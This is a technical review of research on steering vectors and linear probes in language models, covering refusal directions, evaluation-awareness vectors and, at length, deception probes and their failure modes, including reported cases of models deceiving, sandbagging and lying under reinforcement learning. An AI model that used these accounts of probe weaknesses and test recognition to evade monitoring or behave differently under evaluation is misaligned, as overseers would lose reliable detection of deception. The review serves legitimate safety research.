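Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as "how do I kill a Python process?" To separate these mistaken refusals from warranted ones, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, used three sets of 128 requests: harmful requests, harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection. They kept a harmful or look-alike request only if the model was inclined to refuse it, meaning that its reply was more likely to open with a refusal word than with anything else.

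Subtracting the mean for ordinary requests from the mean for harmful requests gives a vector for warranted refusal. Subtracting it from the mean for look-alike requests gives a vector for mistaken refusal. The two vectors overlapped, and this problem remained with look-alikes from other collections.

We should expect the two vectors to overlap somewhat. Suppose three coordinates measure actual harm, alarming wording and the inclination to refuse. Harmful requests are at (1, 1, 1), look-alikes at (0, 1, 1) and ordinary requests at (0, 0, 0). Subtracting ordinary requests from each of the other two gives the vectors (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.82. Both vectors include alarming wording and the inclination to refuse because ordinary requests have neither.

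This design changes the positives and keeps the negatives, but we can also use the same three sets to see what changing the negatives would do. Subtracting the second vector from the first cancels the ordinary requests and leaves harmful minus look-alike, which is (1, 0, 0). This direction captures harm but not alarming wording. The model tends to refuse both sets, so the direction doesn't capture refusal either. Look-alikes are therefore the right negatives for detecting harm, but finding a refusal direction requires negatives that the model answers.

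### Format or context in evaluation-awareness vectors

Models can often tell tests from ordinary use, and researchers look for a direction that represents this distinction. The obvious contrast is between benchmark questions and real users' messages. Benchmark questions tend to be rigidly formatted, often as multiple choice, while users' messages tend to be casual. A vector from this contrast may therefore represent whether the model treats the prompt as a test, or just how the prompt is formatted.

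*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six models, ranging from 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters, to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain their reasoning. In models below 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the stated reasons. In the largest models, that share fell to about 60%, while the share for recognising a known benchmark and reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. The paper also traced the verdicts of two Phi-3 models to individual tokens. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one.

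Both findings concern how the models classify prompts. Singh and Chaudhary also built steering vectors, as the mean difference between evaluation and deployment prompts in a set of 204, but they never varied that contrast, so we can't tell from their evidence whether the vectors capture format or context. Their main plot of the vectors' accuracy on a second dataset doesn't help much either, because it shows only how far the AUROC is from 0.5, not in which direction. A vector that ranked evaluations below ordinary use would look as strong as one that ranked them correctly, and such a reversal might occur if format and context were correlated differently in the two datasets.

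*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) sets out a design that could answer the question. It crosses two contexts, evaluation and deployment, with two formats, benchmark and casual. Each kind of prompt can be written as (context, format), with 1 for evaluation or benchmark and 0 for deployment or casual. The usual contrast is (1, 1) − (0, 0), which mixes context and format equally. Holding the format fixed gives (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), which is context alone. In practice, the cells also differ in subject matter, because the benchmark questions come from standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, while the casual evaluation prompts are opening turns from a dialogue dataset.

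Wrapping the same task in different framings avoids that problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt presents the task as a user's request for help and the other presents it as a test, for instance by naming a benchmark. According to the paper, such a probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. The matching rules out many of them, but a probe trained on explicit mentions of tests may detect little more than those words, and 16 pairs cannot cover many ways of phrasing them.

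*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tested how much a prompt's phrasing affects the resulting direction. It combined several evaluation framings with several deployment framings around identical task text, so any difference between the directions had to come from the framing. Because the framings are crossed, one can change only one side of the contrast by holding the evaluation framing fixed and varying the deployment framing. Even the ranking of models changed from one pair of framings to another. Averaging over many framings can correct this, but testing on more examples can't.

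### Which training pairs steer reliably

Vectors that point in different directions may still steer equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using the method of Panickssery and colleagues with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per behaviour. Steering counted as successful if it increased the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour relative to its score for the other answer. It had the opposite effect on about a third of the test questions, with the proportion ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

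Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours whose training pairs scored high on either of two measures. The first was agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall vector. The second was the distance between the two classes along the vector, relative to their spread.

The accuracy of a trained classifier would have been a poor substitute for the second measure, because a logistic classifier separated the training examples almost perfectly even for behaviours that barely responded to steering. This is unsurprising with 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions.

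Braun then built a separate vector for each behaviour from each of seven types of prompt. Some ended in the chosen answer, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some gave five worked examples, and some combined these. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type was clearly better than the rest. A behaviour that steered badly with one type usually steered badly with the others, which suggests that much of the unreliability comes from how the model represents the behaviour.

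Opening the prompts with an instruction or worked examples made the pair differences agree much more closely, but it did not make steering more reliable. With an instruction and no answer attached, ten pairs were enough to give nearly the final vector for most behaviours, whereas prompts that contained only the question and answer needed about 150. This is probably because every pair contains the same instruction and so differs in the same way, as with stock phrases in neutral sentences. Agreement is useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but a researcher can't improve a vector just by making the pairs more uniform. These experiments changed positives and negatives together, so they don't show which side was responsible.

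Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between steering quality and the size of the gap between positive and negative activations. This need not contradict Braun, because Braun's first measure ignores length and the second divides the gap by the spread.

The questions used to build the pairs can matter more than the pairs' labels. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares two vectors, each the average of 80 differences between activations for a correct and a wrong answer. One vector came from questions where the model, roughly speaking, leaned towards the correct answer, and the other from questions where it leaned towards the wrong one. The vectors pointed in opposing directions when projected onto two dimensions, although both were labelled correct minus wrong. Such vectors may track how likely the model rates an answer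 more than whether the answer is true.

### Splitting a vector into its parts

Some researchers accept a mixed direction and try to separate its components afterwards. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) contrasted answers to medical questions with answers to Alpaca's general instructions. They chose Alpaca so that the subtraction would cancel generic assistant behaviour and leave what is specific to medicine.

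They paired each positive activation with the most similar negative activation in its batch and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network rewrites each difference as a sum of about four directions from a learned list of 16. After filtering, the list for one layer of Qwen2.5 7B contained directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases and their complications.

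Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistent each direction was by steering replies to 128 instructions, having a language model name the main concept that steering had introduced in each reply, and averaging the similarity between those names. For the medical data, the plain difference in means scored between 0.14 and 0.21 across two models and two layers in each, and the separated directions averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. Part of the improvement came from the filtering.

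A second dataset contrasted unsafe replies with safe ones. The separated directions included hacking, explosives and, more surprisingly, statements that a request is illegal. At one layer, the plain difference in means scored higher than the average of its parts (0.50 versus 0.44) because it had become almost entirely a vector for cyberattacks. A direction can therefore be consistent and still represent a narrower concept than its label suggests.

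The negatives shape these results, although the study never varied them directly. Alpaca covers so many subjects that nearly any medical content distinguishes the positives from the negatives, so the parts are mostly medical topics. Negatives from another field of science would presumably remove the research vocabulary. Pairing also changes the comparison, because several positives can share one negative. When they do, the average of the paired differences no longer equals the difference in means. It gives more weight to the negatives that most resemble the positives, much as hard-negative sampling does. The study also introduced the autoencoder and the filtering, so the effect of pairing alone is unknown.

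In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) clean the activations before computing the vector. They use a much larger autoencoder, with 131,072 features, and keep the 1,000 to 10,000 features whose average activity differs most between positives and negatives. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting improved the difference-in-means vector on five of six behaviours. For coordination with other AI systems, the gain from steering rose from 38 to 46 percentage points. For refusal, every setting made steering worse. Each behaviour had 50 test prompts, so one prompt changes the result by two points, and the best setting varied by behaviour.

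This filter removes features that differ little between the two sets, which helps against random noise. It can't remove a confound that runs through the whole dataset, such as an exclamation mark that ends only the positive sentences, because the confound is among the features that differ most. Removing it requires negatives that share it.

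## Whether the direction that detects a property also controls it

Researchers often use a single direction both to detect a property and to steer with it. However, a probe needs a direction along which positives score higher than negatives, while a steering vector needs to change what the later layers do. Contrasting two sets of activations shows what separates them, but not which of those differences the network uses to produce its output.

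### Filters and patterns

The same problem arises in brain research. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from recordings. A pattern describes how the recordings change when the signal changes.

Suppose one electrode picks up a brain signal s plus the heartbeat d, and another picks up only the heartbeat:

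x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The best filter is (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. The pattern is (1, 0), because raising s by 1 raises x₁ by 1 and does not change x₂. A surgeon who took the filter's weights to show which electrodes picked up the signal would wrongly conclude that the second one did.

The second electrode is a suppressor, a variable that carries no information about the target but helps cancel noise in another variable that does. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it corrects for age, which gives age a nonzero weight.

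Steering with a filter can have unwanted effects. Adding the filter (1, −1) to the recordings mimics a rise of 2 in the brain signal together with a fall of 1 in the heartbeat, while adding the pattern (1, 0) mimics a rise in the brain signal alone.

In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel distinguishes them. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the Fisher discriminant uses the second channel to cancel some of the noise in the first. It points along (1, 2), giving the second channel twice as much weight as the first, even though the second carries no information about the class on its own. The discriminant's score correlates at 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

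To turn a filter w into a pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by Σ_h, the covariance of all the data with both classes pooled. If π is the share of positives and both classes have covariance Σ, then Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ. For the discriminant w = Σ⁻¹δ, this gives

Σ_h w = [1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The bracket is just a number, so the discriminant's pattern is the difference in means.

This conversion removes the influence of noise that has the same average in both classes, but not that of a confound, whose average differs between them. In the earlier deception example, with obedient role-play as negatives, the pattern is (2, 0, 2), which still includes instruction-breaking.

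### Concept vectors based on patterns

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction between filters and patterns to concept activation vectors. These vectors usually come from a classifier's weights, so they are filters. The paper proposes using the pattern instead, which for two classes is again the difference in means.

They also prove that shared noise tilts a classifier. Suppose the concept lies along (1, 0), each coordinate has independent noise of variance σ², and a further source of noise moves both coordinates up or down together, with variance ½ in each. Among vectors that separate the class means by the same amount, the one with the least noise is

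(1, −1/(1 + 2σ²))

Both logistic regression and support vector machines favour the less noisy vector. With σ² = 0.1, it points 40 degrees away from the concept. As σ² shrinks to zero, it approaches (1, −1), the filter in the heartbeat example.

To test this in image networks, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions and brightened X-rays of hands. They also generated pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the beak, defined each class. This let them compare activations for the same picture with and without the concept, and they treated the difference as the true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's weights were. The weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

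The alignment test somewhat favours the difference in means, because the direction it compares vectors against is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. A more independent test is whether a vector is useful for correcting a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to ignore the timestamps by penalising reliance on the concept vector. Before retraining, an attribution method assigned 62% of the relevance for VGG16's diagnosis to the timestamp. Retraining reduced this share to 54% with the best of four classifier vectors and to 26% with the difference in means.

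The gains were less clear in other networks. When every test picture had a timestamp, the difference in means raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best classifier vector. But it lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%. On the X-rays, a logistic vector corrected ResNet-18 better than the difference in means did. Pahde and colleagues add that filters may be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

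### From the discriminant to the difference in means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the split in language models. Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker also tested directions between the discriminant and the difference in means, using the formula

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. As in ridge regression, a large λ gives nearly the difference in means, and a smaller one corrects more for variation within classes. With enough data, w_λ would approach the Fisher discriminant as λ shrank to zero. Here there were fewer examples than dimensions, so at the smallest values of λ it approached the part of δ that lies outside the directions in which the training examples vary within a class.

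A direction could appear to steer well just by disturbing the model more, so a fair comparison also has to hold that disturbance equal. Sadeghi and Becker measured it as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each model and concept, they compared every direction at the divergence that the difference in means produced at one fixed strength, which was between 0.001 and 0.003 nats.

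The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and the concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words such as "great" relative to negative ones such as "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

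In all six combinations, detection was best when λ was between one and three times the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering was strongest when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means.

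They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The best steering direction was nearer the difference in means than the best probe was in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 55 of those 59, the range of near-best steering directions did not overlap the range of near-best probes. The one exception was an early layer of Llama, where the difference in means had almost no effect on truthfulness. The 60 results are not independent, since they come from three models and two datasets.

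Much of the difference in effect between directions is explained by a simple model in which only the part of a push along δ changes the behaviour. The effect then depends on the size of push the budget allows and on the cosine between w_λ and δ. Directions near the best probe had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, and the budget allowed pushes along them just 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as along δ. For truthfulness in Llama, the predicted effect was 38% of that of the difference in means, and the measured effect was 21%. Across all the directions tested, predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were consistently too low for Gemma, and for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, apparently because other components of the push contributed.

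Exactly which direction steers best is less certain. For sentiment, intermediate directions at first steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, but most of this advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompts for probing too. Before that, the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. The table gives sentiment steering effects as multiples of the effect of the difference in means.

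| Model | Best intermediate direction, different texts | Best intermediate direction, matched texts | λ = average variance, different texts | λ = average variance, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | 1.56 | 1.31 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Gemma | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts had the opposite effect. The advantage of an intermediate direction rose from 7% to 87%, mainly because the difference in means became much weaker. Rotating activations instead of adding a vector also gave intermediate directions an advantage for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, although the intervention was stronger on the test questions than the budget on neutral text suggests. The best directions for steering were still nearer the difference in means than the best directions for probing, both with matched texts and in the four cases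 where rotation could reach the budget.

The choice of negatives matters more directly for steering because the difference in means, unlike the discriminant, doesn't give less weight to confounds that vary widely within each class. Removing these confounds from the steering vector requires negatives that share them with the positives.

### Whether steering can single out a direction

A vector that steers well may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never identify a unique steering vector. For a small push, the model's output scores (its logits) change approximately in proportion to the push:

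change in logits ≈ αJv

Here α is the steering strength, v is the steering vector, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the logits respond to small changes in the activation. If some nonzero vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives a vector that steers identically, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the network is smooth enough for the approximation, the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and steering can affect the output. The argument also needs a v₀ that has no effect on the output for any prompt. Their assumptions don't guarantee that such a vector exists, because J differs between prompts and the vocabulary has many more entries than an activation has coordinates.

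Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations for 200 prompts varied appreciably along only 57 to 139 directions, out of thousands, and they offer this as evidence that the later layers ignore some directions. But in any model, 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions. The measurement also doesn't show whether the later layers ignore the directions along which activations barely vary, and they acknowledge that they did not verify this.

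They then tested five traits, including formality and sentiment, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They built each vector from 50 contrasting pairs of prompts, added random vectors perpendicular to it, and scored the resulting text with classifiers. On average, the additions changed the scores by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the researchers' cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

The added vectors changed the model's logits, so the model was not ignoring them. A perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. The classifiers mostly failed to detect these changes, but that doesn't make the two interventions equivalent.

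Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular one did. Geometry alone would produce that result. Adding the perpendicular vector moves the activation by one vector length, while replacing v with a random vector, which is nearly perpendicular to it in a space with this many dimensions, moves it by about √2 lengths. If all directions mattered equally, the effect of adding would be about 0.71 times the effect of replacing. The measured ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, so perpendicular additions may have had somewhat less effect in Llama than geometry alone would produce.

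They also compared outputs across three sets of prompts: ones like those used to build the vectors, ones on new topics and ones in new genres. Equivalence did not break down on new topics or genres, but it was weaker than in the main test. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations even on prompts like those used to build the vectors, well above their threshold. They attribute this to noisy classifiers. The tests support the modest claim that many different vectors can produce text that a coarse classifier scores similarly.

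Successful steering doesn't establish that a vector would detect only the intended property if reused as a probe. Suppose longer sentences have activations further along v₀, and the later layers ignore that direction. Adding v₀ to a sentiment vector would leave its steering effect unchanged, but a probe using the new vector would score longer sentences higher.

### Truth or probability

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* raises the more basic objection that directions labelled as correctness, safety or social bias may track the model's own answer probabilities. An answer basin is the set of continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. If a model reaches the answer 12 by three lines of reasoning with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the basin for 12 has a mass of 0.6. According to the hypothesis, activations at the end of an answer reflect the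 mass of that answer's basin relative to the alternatives.

Models tend to give correct answers more probability mass, so correctness and mass are usually correlated. To separate them, the paper trained some probes on questions where the correct answer had more mass than the wrong one, and others on questions where it had less. The labels were right in both cases. Across four models and three datasets, the first group always chose correct answers more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, while the second group always did worse than the baseline.

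A probe can learn to find correct answers even when trained only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable answer in each pair as the positive. In the paper, such a probe for Qwen2.5 7B chose the correct answer 78% of the time on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline.

Steering gave a similar result in Gemma 3 4B. A fixed vector, made by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct answers, favoured whichever answer the model had already given more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

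The best reply is that a model's probabilities may reflect what it represents as true, so when it prefers a wrong answer, it may represent that answer as correct. A direction for what the model represents as true would then score the wrong answer higher, and training against that preference would reverse the probe. The experiments are strong evidence that these directions don't track the dataset's labels independently of the model's preferences, but they don't show whether the directions represent probability or apparent truth that influences probability.

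The paper's results also suggest that mass is not the whole explanation. In a test on school mathematics problems, where the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe trained on questions where the correct answer was the less probable one chose a correct response for 71% of new questions. A probe trained on questions where the correct answer was the more probable one reached 79%, a difference of 15 questions out of 188. A probe that had learned only to score improbable answers higher should have done much worse on questions where the model was usually right. The steering reversal was found in one small model, with vectors built only from questions where the correct answer was the more probable one.

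Answer probability is a confound that the choice of questions can reverse. Suppose a correct answer differs from a wrong one by 0.2 along a correctness direction, and the more probable answer differs from the less probable one by 1 along a perpendicular direction. Subtracting the wrong answer from the correct one gives (0.2, 1) on questions where the correct answer is more probable, and (0.2, −1) where the wrong answer is. These vectors are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.92, although their correctness components are equal. Averaging them in equal numbers gives (0.2, 0). Building a probe or steering vector from such a balanced set would test whether anything remains once probability cancels.

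### What a steering test adds

A detection score shows how well a direction separates two sets of examples. A steering test adds evidence that the network's output depends on activations along that direction, if the effect is larger than that of a push in a random direction with the same side effect. A direction can fail this test and still be a good detector, because a network may represent information that it doesn't use for the output being measured.

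Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" by contrasting factual questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts with those it answered correctly at least once. Steering towards "unknown" increased "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had given inconsistent wrong answers. A random direction with the same side effect increased them by only 1 to 9 points, so the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction.

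But the models had already declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions in the positive set, depending on the model. The contrast was therefore largely between questions a model declined and questions it could answer correctly. A direction for declining to answer would detect the positives well and pass the same steering test as a direction for lacking knowledge.

A confound can pass both tests whenever the network uses it. If the positives are deceptive replies and the negatives are obedient role-play, the direction (2, 0, 2) separates the two sets and may make the model more deceptive when added. It may also make the model break more instructions, which a test that measures only deception would miss. A side-effect budget on neutral sentences could miss this too, because those sentences contain no instructions to break. To find out whether the negatives removed the confound, a researcher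 has to measure instruction-breaking separately, or build a second vector with disobedient but honest replies as negatives and compare the two vectors' effects.

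## What lie and deception probes learn from different contrasts

Most research on deception probes builds on a design that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They took true facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and inserted each one as a model's reply under two system prompts. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaced "honest" with "dishonest". They then trained a logistic probe to tell the two conditions apart from the activations over the reply.

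The probe skips the last five tokens of each fact. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, so the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true. The probe also skips the system prompt. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses the design with 306 facts, points out that the prompt contains the label, so a probe that used it could succeed just by detecting the label.

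Despite its simple training data, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on more realistic deception, such as a simulated trader hiding an insider tip or a model deliberately underperforming on a test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it detected at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, even though the probe's score for a reply is the average over its tokens. When they set the threshold from average scores, detection fell to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

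The false alarms mentioned earlier often involve fiction. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Parrack and colleagues in which the probe flagged stories and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, it also flagged many innocent pieces of fiction.

These errors are less surprising given that the training data contain no lies. The replies are true facts, cut short, under both instructions. The probe's label is therefore "the instruction asked for dishonesty" and not "the model lied". Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when the instructions are equally common:

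agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 80% of the time when told to deceive, the labels agree on 87.5% of replies. With inserted true facts both rates are zero, and the agreement is one half, the same as for a coin toss. The direction must still pick up something that accompanies real lies, or it would not have found the insider trader. But the training data leave open whether that is an intention to deceive, obedience to a dishonest instruction, or playing a part.

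### Five contrasts in use

Other researchers have contrasted honest and dishonest examples in different ways. The table lists the five main contrasts, with the features that could let a probe succeed without detecting lies.

| Contrast | Positive example | Negative example | What else may separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa." | "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia." | How probable the statement is |
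| One statement, two instructions | A true fact after an instruction to be dishonest | The same fact after an instruction to be honest | The instruction itself |
| Role-play with an incentive | A character with a reason to deceive does so | A character with a reason to be truthful is truthful | The character's situation |
| Two replies in one context | A reply that contradicts the system prompt's information | A reply that repeats it | Whether the reply matches the prompt |
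| A follow-up question | The answer to "Did you lie?" after a lie | The answer to the same question after an honest reply | The earlier instruction, and the word "yes" |

Some of these designs already contain negatives chosen to remove a confound. Datasets of true and false statements usually include negated sentences, such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", because *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that a direction learned only from affirmative sentences mixes truth with whether the sentence is negated.

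Cooney and colleagues took similar care with their follow-up probe. They asked a model which country a city is in, after telling it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked whether it had lied, and the probe reads the activation at its "yes" or "no". Models told to be honest and models told to deny lying both answer "no", so the probe can't classify every case correctly from the answer alone.

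Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on DolusChat, a collection of 129,776 replies that pairs a truthful and a false reply to the same conversation. This pairing should stop the probe from using the context. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that some of the deceptive replies followed an injected instruction to deceive, while others arose without one. The detector's overall AUROC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. It separated the instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely distinguished the spontaneous ones, so the high overall AUROC mostly reflects the instructed lies, which are easier to detect.

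### What 2,000 probes have in common

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to see which choices matter in the Goldowsky-Dill design. They varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the reply tokens the probe reads. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% and the facts 4.5%.

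They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. The small effect of the facts is weak evidence for this, because each fact appears once under each instruction and so cancels in the difference in means, as does anything else a matched pair shares. The facts can affect the result only if an instruction changes the activations differently for different facts. A contrast between instructions to write formally and casually, which has nothing to do with intentions, should show the same pattern. The 70.6% is more informative. Rewording the two instructions changes the direction a great deal, as expected if only the instructions differ between the classes. We can't tell whether the honest or the dishonest wording mattered more, since each new pair changed both.

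Natarajan and colleagues then tested whether a better instruction pair would fix the probe. They wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion, forgery and white lies, and another 34 pairs that phrase honesty and dishonesty in different ways. Across ten test sets, the probe from the original pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a small held-out sample from three of the sets, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 type-specific probes separately for each test set raised the mean to 0.797.

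The last figure is a ceiling, not an estimate of what a user would get, because it comes from running all 16 probes on each test set and keeping the highest score. The highest of 16 noisy scores is usually too high. The smallest test set has 54 replies, for which an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors of that size, the best score would be too high by about 0.12 on average, which is more than the gain of 0.108. The real error is smaller, since the probes' scores are correlated and most of the test sets are larger. Calling the probes "matched" is also generous, because the highest-scoring probe for a set need not be the one whose name fits the deception in it.

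Two checks suggest that part of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues split each test set in half and chose the best probe on one half, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new scenarios for each of the 16 types. The probe made for a type beat the original probe on 12 of them and was among the top three on 8. So knowing the type in advance helps, but less reliably than you would expect from the 0.797. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training sets on many models and found no benefit. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the rate of correctly clearing honest replies) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

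The original probe did worst on questions about well-known facts where the model's assigned role pressured it to lie. Its AUROC there was 0.374, meaning it ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies more often than not. In one example, a prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to state facts or their opposites did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

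### When the truth is also the expected answer

Jayabahu built a game to isolate this ambiguity. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time, then trained a probe only on conversations with allies to read the true bit.

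On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so no number of ally conversations can determine which of them the probe reads. With a rival they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the answer the game calls for was 0.994. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from its own activations.

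Adding rival conversations to the training data, labelled with the true bit, makes the two labels disagree. A probe trained on this data scored 1.000 on held-out rival conversations, so the truth could still be read from the activations. But this probe had about twice as many training examples, and the true bit appears in the prompt, so the probe may just detect a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation again scored 1.000, but only in deeper layers, and no model that Jayabahu tested lied reliably in that version.

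Good results on the training contrast don't reveal the ambiguity. For one wording of the instructions, Jayabahu compared two probes that both scored perfectly on new ally conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. On the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Fifteen personas

Language models can also play characters who believe false things. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used such characters in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* to test whether probes track the facts or the character's beliefs. They wrote prompts for 15 personas: five from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five from fiction, such as a British wizard, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. Each persona got about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs contradict the facts.

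Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) gave two short, one-sentence answers to every question, one as a helpful assistant and one as the persona. A language model filtered the answers, and the first author then checked by hand that the assistant's answer was right and the persona's was wrong. That left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

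In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. Most existing probes did well, but the prompt alone is enough to identify the label, since every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant". In the shared-persona test, both answers follow the persona prompt, so only the answers differ. For example, the flat-earther's prompt is followed in one case by the claim that the Earth is flat and in the other by the claim that it is round.

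They then built three tests in which a suspected confound points the opposite way from truth.

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, the false answer to the next question is more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** A prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts the persona's belief, but the model has no instruction to state that belief.
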